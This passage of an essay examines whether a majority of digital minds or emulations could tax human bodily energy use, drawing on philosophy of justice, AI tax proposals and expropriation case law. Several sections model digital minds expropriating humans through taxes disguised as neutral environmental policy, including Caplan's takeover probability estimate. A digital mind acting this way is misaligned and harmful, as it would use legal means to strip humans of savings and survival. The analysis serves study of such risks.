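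The estimate of 90% also depends on how quickly people's wants level off. Suppose each tenfold increase in energy above 500 watts adds the same amount to a person's satisfaction. If ten billion people shared the Sun's whole output, each would be about fourteen tenfold steps above 500 watts. With 0.01% of it, each would be ten steps above and roughly 71% as satisfied. To reach 90%, the later steps would have to add less satisfaction than the earlier ones. That is plausible, since it is hard to imagine what one person would do with even a trillion watts.

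Shulman and Bostrom compare humans in such a world to minorities that are expensive to support, including elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The comparison suggests that digital minds could rightly choose to support humans, but it doesn't show that humans would be entitled to that support. An argument for entitlement would have to explain why need matters.

### Necessities and luxuries

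In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), the philosopher Henry Shue objected to cutting emissions wherever it was cheapest, because that could mean cutting what poor people need to live. He thought it unfair to make some people give up necessities so that others could "retain luxuries". Shue later explained in *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* that he had wanted to stop market mechanisms such as cap-and-trade from pricing the poorest people out of energy. If he is right, using more than an equal share does not by itself create a debt, because it also matters what the energy is for.

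The distinction still applies now that clean power is cheap. Shue now uses it for energy as well as emissions. This suits human bodies, because technology can remove most of the emissions from feeding a person but not the person's need for 120 watts. In *Justifying subsistence emissions, past and present*, McLaughlin asks how far the distinction can still justify shielding poor people from the costs of climate policy. He treats this protection as a minimum requirement for any acceptable policy. In *Emissions Sufficientarianism*, Duus-Otterstrom (2024) goes further, arguing that only subsistence emissions are morally permissible, which would allow a person's heating but not their holiday flights.

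The boundary is hard to draw even for food. An article from the Prindle Institute points out that food in general is a necessity, but what someone eats after they are full isn't. A line at 500 watts would be somewhat arbitrary, but any reasonable line would protect the body's 120 watts.

A more serious objection is that needing something doesn't always excuse harming others to get it. In *Justifying Subsistence Emissions*, Vance (2021) argues that subsistence emissions aren't a form of self-defence, because self-defence permits harming someone who is a threat, and the victims of climate change threaten nobody. He compares emitting to survive with a dying person making a cure that releases a gas and kills an innocent roommate, which most people would consider wrong.

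Vance thinks that subsistence emissions, such as those from cooking, are permissible after all because one person's emissions make no perceptible difference. Someone who thinks that small contributions do matter can instead reply that people could cancel the harm they do, unlike the dying person in Vance's example. Growing a basic diet does roughly 6 dollars of unavoidable climate damage a year, which a person could offset by paying for carbon removal.

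People may have both a right to use something and a duty to pay for it. Joel Feinberg described a hiker who breaks into a stranger's cabin during a blizzard and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker does nothing wrong but should compensate the owner, at least if they can afford it. By analogy, a rich human could owe something even for necessities. But the hiker owes the price of the furniture because the owner lost it. A human who eats food from land they already own takes nothing from a digital mind except the chance to buy that land more cheaply. The analogy supports a charge for actual damage and gives a reason to exempt people too poor to pay it.

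Digital minds have necessities too. If there were not enough energy for everyone to survive, 120 watts could keep one human alive or run sixty digital minds at 2 watts each. Both uses would be necessary, so necessity alone would not settle who should get the energy. Shue's distinction between subsistence and luxury helps humans most when digital minds want energy for growth, speed or new copies, and least when existing digital minds would die without it.

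### Needs that nobody chose

Political philosophers have argued for decades about people who need more resources than others to live equally well. John Rawls imagined two people, one content with milk, bread and beans and the other miserable without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If justice required equal welfare, the second would have to receive a larger income, which strikes most people as absurd.

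Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, distinguishes two people who need double the usual resources. One shops at Fortnum's, an expensive London grocer, because he can't be bothered to walk to the market. The other needs half of the resources for dialysis because their kidneys have failed. Cohen thinks that other people should not have to pay for the shopper's wastefulness, but that egalitarians should want to correct the patient's bad luck. Ronald Dworkin, who wanted people to have equal resources, would instead compensate people for cravings they wished they did not have, but not for expensive tastes they were glad to have.

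Dialysis is a good test of the equal-shares argument. One session can use several hundred litres of water, so a patient who has three a week uses far more than other people. If everyone owed for the water they took beyond an equal share, kidney patients would owe too. Hardly anybody would accept this. People usually respond to an expensive need by asking what others should contribute, and some energy and water companies already give larger allowances to people with needs like these.

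Nobody chooses to be born with a metabolism, so by Cohen's standard a human who needs 120 watts resembles the patient more than the shopper. The comparison is harder to extend to digital minds because the gap in need is much larger. The patient needs twice the usual share, while a human would need sixty times as much energy as a 2-watt mind. Cohen also accepts that helping patients might take too much from everyone else, and says that equality can give way to other values, but he insists that the patient would then still be treated unequally.

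Digital minds may also have bad luck. Shulman and Bostrom expect that owners might routinely delete obsolete minds and replace them with newer ones, so many would live short lives though they could live for centuries. If dying young is a great misfortune, these minds could have a strong claim to resources that would extend their lives. Cohen's principle would then require weighing their misfortune against that of humans, and humans would not always come first.

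### Bodily dependence as a claim

*Against AI Welfare* (2025), by John Dorsch and colleagues, offers a reason to put bodies first. A living thing's components constantly break down, and it has to rebuild them with matter and energy from its surroundings. Dorsch and colleagues call this condition precarity and propose it as the basis for deciding what is entitled to care, since scientists can observe it without first settling whether something is conscious. On this view, needing food, water and air is part of what gives humans a claim to care, and it does not measure what they owe.

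Other work on AI ethics relies on similar ideas. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes bodily need and dependence on others as permanent features of human life. It argues that moral theory should start from them rather than treat them as unusual defects. The preprint *Steward, but not care for, artificial intelligence* argues that AI cannot be a proper object of moral concern because it lacks "stake-bearing vulnerability", meaning nothing is really at stake for it.

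A digital mind also stops without a constant supply of energy. But a stored mind can go years without power and then continue, while a human who goes without oxygen for several minutes usually dies. This gives humans a more urgent claim to an uninterrupted supply. A digital mind may still lose something if its owner deletes it or never restarts it.

But precarity cannot be the whole basis of moral claims. Grass and bacteria also rebuild themselves, and few people would give them the same priority as a child. An emulation that felt pain exactly as its human original did would have no precarious body, yet ignoring its pain would be cruel. Dorsch, in *The Collective Risk Structure of AI Welfare*, now argues that AI systems could gain moral standing without precarity or suffering. They might do this by taking part in practices of giving reasons and being held to account, until they came to understand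 themselves as having commitments. Societies would then have to balance the claims of such systems against care for vulnerable living things.

People's bodily needs therefore support a claim to what keeps them alive and healthy, even if digital minds also have claims. That claim does not extend to luxuries such as heating a swimming pool.

### If people could leave their bodies

The replies so far assume that humans cannot stop needing food. Suppose engineers could cheaply emulate anyone, and each emulation ran on 2 watts. In the worked example, becoming an emulation would cut a person's tax from 876 dollars a year to 88 cents. Someone could then argue that the body has become an expensive taste, like Rawls's wines, and that anyone who keeps a body should pay for it.

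Making an emulation of a person would not in itself lower their tax. If the scan left the original person unharmed, they would still have to eat, so the tax would go down only when their body died. Whether the body's death is an acceptable way to save money depends on what the person believes about emulation.

The first person accepts that the emulation would have her memories and character, but she doubts that it would be her. It might be a new person who resembles her. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy would be a distinct person or another instance of the same one. Philosophers who think survival depends on memory and character tend to be optimistic that a person could survive as an emulation, while those who think it depends on the life of a particular organism are not. No experiment could settle the matter, because the emulation would remember having been her whether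 or not it was.

For her, emulation carries a risk of death. Suppose she values her life at 10 million dollars, roughly the figure US agencies use to assess safety rules. At a 4% return, permanently escaping an annual tax of 876 dollars is worth 21,900 dollars, so she would have to be at least 99.8% sure of surviving for emulation to be worth the risk. If it also saved her 15,000 dollars a year in living costs, she would still have to be about 96% sure. Emulation might have other benefits, such as a longer life, but a person with ordinary doubts can reasonably refuse it. Her body is not an expensive taste, and her case is close to the dialysis patient's.

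The second person is confident that he would survive, but his religion forbids him to destroy a body he believes God gave him. Strictly speaking, he has a choice. Knight (2009) explains in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* that Cohen later changed his mind about such cases. He came to think people should not have to bear the cost of an expensive taste if it rests on a judgement about what is valuable. Expecting them to give it up would mean asking them to accept "an alienation from what is deep in them". Cohen contrasted such tastes with his own liking for Diet Coke, which expressed no particular approval of the drink.

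Knight objects that this exception could include almost everything. Even someone who chooses drinks by rolling dice may do so because he values living at random, and a wine lover may be as devoted to wine as a believer is to God. If so, Cohen's position nearly becomes equality of welfare, and others would have to pay for the wine too. Knight suggests instead that deep convictions might sometimes make people less than fully responsible for their choices, which would justify some protection for the religious refuser. Knight also interprets Cohen's exception as applying only to people who held the judgement before they acquired the taste. A government could use a similar test to distinguish the refuser from someone who developed a religious objection only after receiving a tax bill.

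The third person expects to survive and has no religious objection. He simply likes having a body, and prefers real meals and real swims in the sea to virtual ones. By Dworkin's standard he should probably pay, since he is glad to have this preference. Cohen's earlier view seems to imply the same, because this person could now give up his body.

Even so, the person who likes his body has suffered what Dworkin called bad price luck. In Knight's example, Steve learns to prefer steak when it costs 2 pounds, the same as a hamburger, and then the price of steak rises to 10 pounds. Cohen thought Steve deserved compensation if he could not have foreseen the rise. The person who likes his body is in a similar position if he grew up before emulation was possible. An adult who gave up an emulated life and bought a new body would have a much weaker case, because he would know the price in advance. A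 child born with a body after emulation became cheap would have chosen neither the body nor its price, and no one could treat having a body as the child's choice until the child was old enough to decide.

A fair charge for the third person would therefore cover the small amount of damage his body does, and perhaps some of the cost of his luxuries. It would be much harder to justify a charge designed to make him give up a way of life that everyone had when he began it.

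### When the tax would be coercion

A baker who charges a high price for bread does not coerce a hungry customer, but a gang that blocks the road to the bakery and demands money does, because the customer already had a right to use the road. Whether a tax on bodily needs is more like the baker's price or the gang's demand depends on whether humans already have a right to the energy. If everyone is entitled to only 4 watts, the government is charging people for energy that belongs to others. But if the arguments from need are right, it is charging them for energy they already had a right to use.

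A tax on energy is coercive when someone has a claim to the energy, cannot pay for a decent minimum of it, and can escape the tax only by giving up their body. The person with 400,000 dollars in the earlier example could pay the 5-cent tax forever, so it would put pressure on her without coercing her. She could also pay 20 cents if she lived on 500 watts, because her bill would be the same as before. At a dollar per kilowatt-hour, even 500 watts would cost her 4,380 dollars a year in tax, and her money would run out in about 44 years. She would then have to choose between emulation and death. A tenant in a draughty house might face the same choice at a much lower rate, because he could not cut his energy use to 500 watts.

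This applies to all three people, including the one who merely likes his body. His reason for staying biological affects how much he should pay while he can afford it, but it does not make starvation an acceptable penalty for refusing emulation. Vance notes, in a different context, that an action can imply consent only if the person had a reasonable alternative. Someone who signs up for emulation because he can no longer buy food has not freely agreed to it, even if he survives and later enjoys the result.

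The same test protects digital minds. If a mind has a claim to run and its owner will delete it when it can't pay, a tax on its last 2 watts is coercive. Most digital minds would have a better way to avoid the tax, since they could run more slowly, or pause until power became cheaper and then continue as before. A human who gave up a body to avoid the tax could not reverse this if a later government repealed the tax, unless someone had learned how to build a new body and put the mind into it.

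## Would a digital majority have reason to pass such a tax?

Humans write the tax laws today, and they propose energy taxes on the computers that run AI. If digital minds came to outnumber humans and could vote, they could tax the energy that human bodies use in the same way. They would have a strong self-interested reason to do this only while humans used a large share of the world's energy. Wanting land on Earth might give them a reason to tax humans for longer, and some digital minds might support the tax on principle.

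### Taxes on data centres

Virginia has more data centres than any other US state. On 29 June 2026 it enacted the country's first tax on the electricity they use, as Koklanaris (2026) reported in *Va. Has Nation's First Electricity Tax On Data Centers*. The tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for two years from July 2026, and households don't pay it. The operator of a 10-kilowatt digital mind would owe about 960 dollars a year.

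According to National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026), Virginia's tax exempts facilities that mainly provide internet access or communication services, so its main target seems to be AI. Data centres that generate their own wind or solar power pay the full rate, although their power does much less damage. The state refunds any revenue above 600 million dollars a year in proportion to use, so once the industry uses about 55 terawatt-hours in a year, using more doesn't raise its total tax.

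Virginia also exempts data-centre equipment from sales tax, which costs the state about 1.9 billion dollars a year, over three times as much as the new electricity tax can raise. State senators wanted to end the exemption in 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026) describes the electricity tax as part of a compromise that kept the exemption. Operators that invest enough can keep it until 2050, according to Mondaq's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*.

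Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list several federal proposals. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use. Senator Bernie Sanders wants large AI companies to make a one-time contribution of stock to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would have technology firms pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental protection.

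Faivre and Cen point out that governments can choose what a tax measures. A tax on electricity use rewards efficiency, while a tax on reserved capacity rewards steady demand. Ohio already makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A digital mind could escape a tax on use by pausing, but its owner would still owe a charge on reserved capacity.

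Faivre and Cen also see an advantage in the US Senate's rules, which let tax bills pass by a simple majority when most other bills need 60 votes out of 100. The same rule would make it easier for a digital majority to tax human energy use than to pass most other laws against human interests. Faivre and Cen warn that lobbying can weaken a tax while legislators are designing it, so any group with enough influence could protect itself at that stage.

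### Harvesting an AI economy

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider what humans should tax as AI takes over more of the economy. At first wages shrink, but humans still consume most of what the economy produces, so governments can rely on consumption taxes. Later, AI systems use a growing share of output for their own purposes, which a consumption tax doesn't cover, so governments have to tax the AI systems' capital directly.

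Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a problem of harvesting. In their model, a single AI entity owns all capital, and the government cares only about human consumption, which it pays for by taxing that capital. A high tax gives humans more now but leaves less capital to grow. If people value a given percentage increase in consumption equally at any level, the best yearly rate is

τ = 1 − β

Here β is the weight people put on well-being a year from now compared with today. It is commonly about 0.96, so the rate is about 4%.

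Suppose the AI's capital would grow by 20% a year without the tax. With a 4% tax, it grows by about 15% a year, and so does human income. A 20% tax would give humans five times as much at first, but the capital would shrink by 4% a year, and after about nine years humans would be receiving less than under the 4% tax. When people care more about keeping their consumption steady, Korinek and Lockwood get a tax of about 11% rather than 4% for the same growth rate.

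Growiec and colleagues also assume that humans set the policy and that AI does not seize control. They expect energy and land taxes to reduce inequality among humans if the revenue pays for a basic income, though the effect is weaker or less certain than with a tax on capital. A tax on AI output would eventually do little, because the income would go mainly to hardware owners. They also discuss a proposal to cap the production of computing hardware and robots, sell tradable permits to build them, and share the proceeds among citizens.

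### The same taxes with the roles reversed

Korinek and Lockwood give the AI entity no weight in social welfare. That makes sense for a machine with no welfare, but a digital legislature could give humans no weight either. If it applied their tax formula to human wealth and discounted the future at 4% a year, the person with 400,000 dollars invested at 4% would lose her whole return in the first year, about 16,000 dollars. With living costs of 15,000 dollars a year, her money would run out in about 27 years.

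Very fast minds might take her fortune much sooner. If digital minds ran a thousand times faster than humans and discounted the future at 4% per year of their own experience, under the formula they would take half of it in about six days. They might not be so impatient, since they could live for centuries, but the formula protects the taxed group only if whoever sets the tax is patient.

A digital majority could also use an ordinary consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood show that when nobody earns wages, a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a one-off tax on existing wealth. A 100% tax on purchases, for example, halves what a fortune can buy. If AI spending didn't count as consumption, humans would pay the whole tax.

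The exemptions could look reasonable too. Korinek and Lockwood apply a standard result in economics, that taxes should generally fall on final consumption and not on goods that firms use in production. A digital majority could follow this rule by taxing energy for homes and exempting energy for computing. It could classify running a digital mind as production, even when the mind was enjoying itself. In the worked example, each human would still owe 876 dollars a year, and digital minds would owe nothing.

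For AI economies of the later kind, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing only robots that AI systems own. This tax explicitly depends on who owns the robot, so a digital legislature could reverse it by changing which owner the law specifies. A uniform energy tax would apply regardless of ownership, but it would fall more heavily on whoever needed more energy. On present hardware that would mainly be digital minds, so they would have reason to oppose it.

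### Why emulations might leave human property alone

Hanson suggests that emulations might hesitate to take human property if they depended on the same legal, financial and political systems as humans. A court that let an emulation seize a human's shares might later let other emulations seize that emulation's shares. Emulations might also hesitate because they had human friends and relatives.

Shared law is a weaker protection against taxation, because owners of other property might see little reason to worry about a lawful tax on human energy use. They would worry more if the rate suddenly rose or the exemptions plainly served one group.

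Emulations might have personal ties to few humans. Hanson's best analogy for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today. If nearly all emulations were copied from 500 people, and each of those people was close to 200 others, emulations would have personal ties to at most 100,000 people out of ten billion. Later friendships could add more, but a fast emulation would experience a long wait for a human friend to finish a sentence.

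The economist Bryan Caplan thought Hanson's argument was much too weak. In a review for Econlib (2016), he predicted that humans would stay in charge of AI systems with robot-like psychology, but that human-like emulations would probably do terrible things to humans. Emulations could live through thousands of years in one human year. Caplan calculated that even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over a human year would be around 40%.

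The arithmetic is correct for about a hundred generations, for instance 3,000 years of experience divided into generations of 30 years:

1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup> ≈ 39%

If emulations ran at only a thousand times human speed, a year would contain about 33 such generations and the chance would be 15%. Caplan offered the 0.5% as an illustration and gave no evidence for it.

The calculation also assumes that each generation's 0.5% chance of expropriating humans is independent of what earlier generations did. It probably isn't, because each generation inherits laws and attitudes from the last. Suppose there is a 5% chance that emulation society is hostile, with a 10% chance of expropriation in each generation, and a 95% chance that it is friendly and never expropriates anyone. The first generation's overall chance is still 0.5%, but the chance over a hundred generations is only 5%. A hostile society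 would probably act early, so a long peace would be good evidence that the society was friendly.

What happens in one generation can also raise the risk in later ones. Personal ties to humans might fade, and small tax increases might make larger ones seem normal. If the chance rose steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% over the hundred generations, the total chance would be 63%. A constant chance would have to be below about 1 in 2,000 per generation to keep the total below 5%.

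Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he replied that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could give, when he had written only of "a reasonable hope". He expected the age of emulations to last a year or two of human time, and said he could say little about what might happen to humans after that.

Caplan argued on Econlib that humans were "likely to be wiped out" within a year. His calculation supports a weaker claim, since it gives a probability below one half and concerns the loss of property, not lives. But Hanson's answer doesn't solve the main problem, because it offers hope for only two years and some people need their savings to last for decades.

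### What a majority would gain

Digital minds would have less reason to take humans' energy as the digital economy grew. If humans use *H* and digital minds use *D*, taking all the human energy increases the digital supply by a fraction *H*/*D*. In the worked example, both groups use 20 terawatts, so taking the human share would double what digital minds have. In the table, human use stays fixed while the digital economy grows.

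| Digital energy use | Human share of the total | Increase for digital minds from taking it all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 terawatts | 50% | 100% |
| 200 terawatts | 9% | 10% |
| 2,000 terawatts | 1% | 1% |
| 20,000 terawatts | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Growth to the scale in the last row would produce disastrous waste heat on Earth, so it would have to happen mostly in space. Self-interest would therefore be most dangerous early on, while humans and digital minds depended on the same power stations.

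Fast growth would also change Caplan's calculation. Hanson expects an emulation economy to double every month or faster, which Caplan thinks absurd. If it doubled monthly, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten months. Suppose the chance of expropriation started at 0.5% per generation and fell in proportion to the gain relative to the economy. Over a hundred generations in a year, the total chance would be about 6% instead of 39%. This assumes that human energy is the only thing to gain from expropriation.

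Humans might own much more than they use. Hanson says they could own most of the emulation economy for a while. If they owned 90% of all capital, taking it would make digital minds ten times as rich. An energy tax would be a poor way to take this wealth, because a rich person who lived modestly would owe little. A majority that wanted the capital would do better with a tax on wealth or consumption.

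Digital minds would also pay any general energy tax. They would pay half of it in the worked example and 99.9% in the last row of the table. Even if they received all the revenue as a dividend, the tax would make them give up some useful energy. Suppose energy costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and the tax adds 5. If digital minds responded as households do to small price changes, they would use about 8.5% less. Each kilowatt-hour they gave up would have been worth about 2.5 cents more to them than it cost, so they would lose about 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour of their original use.

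Humans would pay digital minds nearly 5 cents for every kilowatt-hour of their own earlier use. The digital minds' loss would therefore exceed their gain once they used more than about twenty times as much energy as humans. This calculation assumes that the tax would not reduce any harm from energy use. If waste heat had become dangerous, digital minds might want the tax for protection.

A coalition could avoid this loss by exempting its own uses, and it wouldn't have to include every digital mind. Owners of large data centres might join with humans who live in efficient flats in warm cities to exempt computing, leaving people in cold, draughty houses to pay. The coalition would lose no computing, so even a small gain from taxing humans might be enough to keep the tax in place. But other digital minds might object, especially if they sold goods to humans or feared being left out of the next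 exemption.

### Why land could remain tempting

Growth in space can make human energy use a trivial share of the total, but it doesn't add land to the Earth. Farms cover about a third of that land. If humans kept only that third and digital minds had the rest, taking the farms would increase the digital minds' land by half, however large their economy in space became. Digital minds might not want all the farmland, since solar panels work well in deserts, but land in cities and near power lines would be harder to replace.

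Distance matters more to fast minds. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach a geostationary satellite and return. That delay would feel like four minutes to a mind running a thousand times faster than a human. Minds that worked closely together would want their computers near one another, and the best places might be cities where humans already lived.

Digital minds could buy the land that human bodies need, but by taxing its rent they could get income from it without paying the owners. Those that owned land would oppose such a tax unless they could exempt their own sites. Minds that lived in orbit would have little use for the land, but they might still vote for the tax to get the revenue.

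### Voting for the tax on principle

Digital minds could also support the tax without being greedy or hostile. They might share human values but think that getting the most welfare from scarce resources matters more than protecting property. Many human voters accept taxing rich people, who would gain little from spending the money, to help poor people, who would gain more. A digital voter could apply the same reasoning to energy.

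Growth in the energy supply elsewhere would not weaken the case for the tax for a voter who cared about total welfare. Twenty terawatts would be only 0.1% of a 20,000-terawatt supply, a negligible gain to a selfish voter, but it could still run ten trillion minds at 2 watts each.

Human values also include respect for property, gratitude to parents and loyalty to friends. Most people do not maximise welfare when they vote. Rich countries spend well under 1% of national income on foreign aid, although the money would often do far more good abroad than at home. Emulations of such people would probably have the same values and voting habits, but these would protect humans less if the emulations felt more loyalty to each other than to humans.

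Whether a digital majority would pass such a tax could depend on how much energy each digital mind needed. Suppose a voter would override property rights only if the same energy would produce at least a hundred times as much welfare elsewhere, and suppose each digital mind had as much welfare as a human. She would support taking a human's 2 kilowatts if it could run a thousand minds at 2 watts each, but not if it could run only forty at 50 watts each. If each mind needed 10 kilowatts, she would have a welfare reason to leave the energy with humans.

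Voters who cared about welfare might also care how humans fared. Taxing all human energy use until people could no longer afford to live would free 2 kilowatts per person. Taxing only use above 500 watts could free as much as three-quarters of that while leaving people about the minimum for a decent life. Digital minds that wanted the energy without killing people would therefore have good reason to exempt basic human needs.

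## Can an environmental purpose make expropriation legitimate?

The fifth premise of the tax argument is that a neutral tax with an environmental purpose would make the loss of human property look legitimate. "Legitimate" can mean accepted by the public, upheld by courts or morally justified, and a measure can be any one of these without being the others. Under present law, courts would probably uphold a uniform energy tax even if it slowly ruined people who lived on their savings. An environmental purpose can justify charging people for the damage they do, but not leaving them without what they need when another policy would protect the environment equally well. Voters are more suspicious of such taxes than the premise implies.

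### Expropriation without a change of owner

Much of the international law on this question comes from investment treaties, in which states promise to treat each other's investors fairly. Most of these treaties let a foreign investor bring a claim against a government before a panel of arbitrators instead of a national court. Nearly all require compensation for both direct and indirect expropriation. Expropriation is direct when the state takes title to the property, and indirect when the owner keeps title but loses most of the property's use or value.

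Older treaties don't specify how much an owner must lose before a measure counts as expropriation, and tribunals have developed two tests. Some tribunals look at the measure's effect on the owner, while others look mainly at its purpose and expect owners to bear the cost of any genuine regulation that applies to everyone.

In *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, judged an expropriation by its effect. A company owned mostly by Americans had bought a large stretch of coast in 1970 to build a resort. On 5 May 1978 Costa Rica issued a decree expropriating the land for conservation. The government offered about 1.9 million dollars, and the company wanted about 6.4 million. They argued for two decades, while the company kept possession of land that it could neither develop nor sell.

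The tribunal accepted that protecting the environment was a proper public purpose, but held that this did not change the duty to pay compensation or the amount owed. It did not analyse Costa Rica's detailed evidence about the site's ecology. It wrote that environmental measures that expropriate, "no matter how laudable and beneficial to society as a whole", are like any other expropriation in this respect. It valued the land at 4.15 million dollars as of 1978 and awarded 16 million, including interest.

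To set the price, the tribunal had to decide when the expropriation happened. It said that a state can take property "gradually and by small steps", even if no single step is presented as a taking, and that a government's intention matters less than the effect on the owner. This reasoning seems to fit a tax that rises a little every year. But both sides agreed that Costa Rica had expropriated the land, so the tribunal didn't have to decide how much an ordinary regulation or tax may cost an owner before it counts as expropriation.

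California banned MTBE, a petrol additive that was contaminating drinking water. Methanex, a Canadian company that made an ingredient of it, claimed nearly a billion dollars from the United States under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The tribunal rejected the whole claim in its *Final Award of the Tribunal on Jurisdiction and Merits* (2005). It held that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. In *The Final Decision in Methanex v. United States*, Mann welcomed this as a clear statement that environmental laws will almost never count as expropriation. He had argued for that result as lead author of a brief to the tribunal.

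The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Costa Rica took the land itself, while California acted to stop companies from polluting water and kept nothing for its own use. A resource tax resembles both measures in part, because it discourages a harmful activity and transfers money to the state. The tests give opposite answers when a rule that applies to everyone leaves some owners with nothing, since a tribunal that considered only the effect would order compensation and one that considered only the purpose would not.

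### When a tax becomes expropriation

Tribunals give governments more freedom to tax than to take land, because every tax takes property without compensation. In *Burlington v. Ecuador* (2012), another ICSID tribunal explained the limit on that freedom. Burlington, an American oil company, was entitled by contract to a share of the oil it produced. When oil prices rose, Ecuador introduced a 50% tax on the revenue Burlington earned from prices being higher than when each contract began, and later raised the tax to 99%. By Ecuador's figures, oil from one field was worth $83.20 a barrel in November 2007, of which Burlington kept $31.37.

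The tribunal said that international law forbids discriminatory and confiscatory taxes. It described a tax as confiscatory if it is so high that taxpayers have to abandon their property or sell it at a distress price. A tax amounts to expropriation only if the investment as a whole can no longer earn a commercial return. Neither lower profits nor discrimination is enough by itself. Evidence that a government meant to drive the owner out can support a finding of expropriation but can't replace evidence of the tax's effect.

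By this standard, even the 99% tax was not expropriation. The tribunal noted that a windfall tax normally affects only part of an investor's profits. When Burlington refused to pay, Ecuador first moved to seize the company's share of the oil and then took over the oilfields. Ecuador lost the case because the tribunal found that the takeover was an unlawful expropriation, according to *ICSID tribunal awards roughly USD380 million in compensation for illegal expropriation* (2017) by IISD, a sustainable development research institute.

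Other tribunals have disagreed about whether the same tax was expropriation. IISD's *Burlington v. Ecuador* reports that the tribunal in a case brought by the oil company Perenco also decided that it was not, while the tribunal in a case brought by Occidental decided in 2012 that it was.

Governments have also used taxes to target a particular owner. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about 50 billion dollars to shareholders in the oil company Yukos. The tribunal found that Russia had used enormous tax bills mainly to bankrupt the company and transfer its assets to the state. Dutch courts rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025.

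Newer treaties tend to favour the purpose test. A clause that the United States has used since 2004 provides that non-discriminatory measures to protect health, safety or the environment are not indirect expropriation, except in rare circumstances. The trade agreement between Canada and the European Union combines the two tests by treating such a measure as expropriation only if its impact is so severe relative to its purpose that it seems manifestly excessive. Some treaties also let the two countries' tax authorities block a claim by agreeing that a tax is not expropriation.

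*Eco Oro v. Colombia* (2021) concerned an environmental ban on mining in high mountain wetlands that supply much of Colombia's water. A majority of the tribunal decided that the ban was not expropriation, but a different majority decided that officials had treated the mining company unfairly. In 2024 the tribunal awarded the company no damages.

### How a human claimant would fare

A person taxed by her own government would usually have no claim under an investment treaty, since these treaties protect foreigners. Someone with property abroad might have a claim, but that country could withdraw from the treaty. Many treaties keep protecting existing investments for ten or twenty years after a withdrawal. That may be too short, since the 25-cent energy tax in the earlier example took 44 years to ruin a person with 400,000 dollars.

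Suppose she does get a hearing. The table shows how much of the $16,000 a year her investments earn would go to the tax.

| Tax per kilowatt-hour | Tax per year | Share of her return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $876 | 5% |
| 25 cents | $4,380 | 27% |
| $1 | $17,520 | 110% |

Under the Burlington test she would probably lose her case against the 25-cent tax, because her investments would still earn 11,620 dollars a year after the tax. She runs out of money only because she also has to pay for food and rent, and a tribunal assessing an investment has no reason to count the owner's living costs. The tax also doesn't force her to sell her shares for less than they are worth, since she can sell a few at a time. A one-dollar tax would exceed her whole return, but even then the government could reply that it had taxed her heating and not her investments.

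Some landowners would have a stronger case. A charge of 1 dollar per square metre on cropland that rents for 4 cents would leave farmers no return and drive many of them off the land, so a tribunal could well call it confiscatory. A family whose house stands on land with a rental value of 100,000 dollars a year would have a weaker case against an 80% tax on that value. They could still earn 20,000 dollars a year by letting the land, but they would have to live elsewhere.

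Human rights law gives people more protection against their own governments. The European Convention on Human Rights protects property but expressly allows states to collect taxes. In *N.K.M. v. Hungary* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights considered a 98% tax on part of a dismissed civil servant's severance pay, which brought the total tax to 52% of the payment. The court ruled that this burden was excessive, partly because parliament had changed the law shortly before she lost her job, leaving her no time to adapt.

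Burlington kept a smaller share of its revenue than she kept of her severance pay, and its claim against the tax failed. Judges who ask how much a tax burdens a particular person can take account of what that person needs to live, so human rights law would probably be a human claimant's best hope. It would help only as long as the digital majority kept the convention and obeyed the court.

### The Ogiek of the Mau Forest

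The Ogiek of Kenya won their case before an international court, but the government has continued to evict them. They are traditionally hunter-gatherers and beekeepers who have lived in the Mau Forest for generations. The forest is also Kenya's largest water catchment, and it has been damaged. According to Thomson Reuters Foundation's *African Court rules Kenya violates forest people's land rights*, illegal settlement, logging and charcoal burning had reduced Kenya's forests to 7% of its land. In October 2009 the Kenya Forest Service gave around 35,000 Ogiek, as well as other settlers, 30 days to leave the forest.

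On 26 May 2017 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled for the Ogiek. It accepted that a state may restrict rights to land in the public interest if the restriction is necessary and proportionate, but it found that evicting the Ogiek was neither. Kenya had offered no evidence that they were the main cause of the damage. Reports that the government had written or helped to write attributed the damage mainly to other settlers, forest land the state had released for settlement, and ill-advised logging concessions. Kenya conceded that the Ogiek were not wholly responsible. The court also criticised the government for expelling the Ogiek without consulting them.

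Lucy Claridge, legal director of Minority Rights Group, one of the organisations behind the case, said the court had recognised that preserving forests does not justify evicting indigenous people. The court's reasoning on land was narrower. It rejected the conservation argument because the facts didn't support it, which leaves open whether a community could be evicted if it were the main cause of damage to the forest.

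This reasoning would favor humans if digital minds produced 99.8% of the waste heat. Under Pigou's rule, humans would still pay the full rate for the other 0.2%. A tax could therefore follow Pigou's rule exactly and still fail the court's proportionality test.

The Ogiek lost their right-to-life claim, and the reasons matter for a tax on bodily needs. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which brought the case, argued that the evictions violated this right because some Ogiek had later died for lack of food, water, shelter or medicine. The court held that the right protects physical life and does not guarantee a decent existence, and that nobody had shown the evictions caused the deaths. People who became poor over several decades would find it even harder to prove that a tax had caused deaths.

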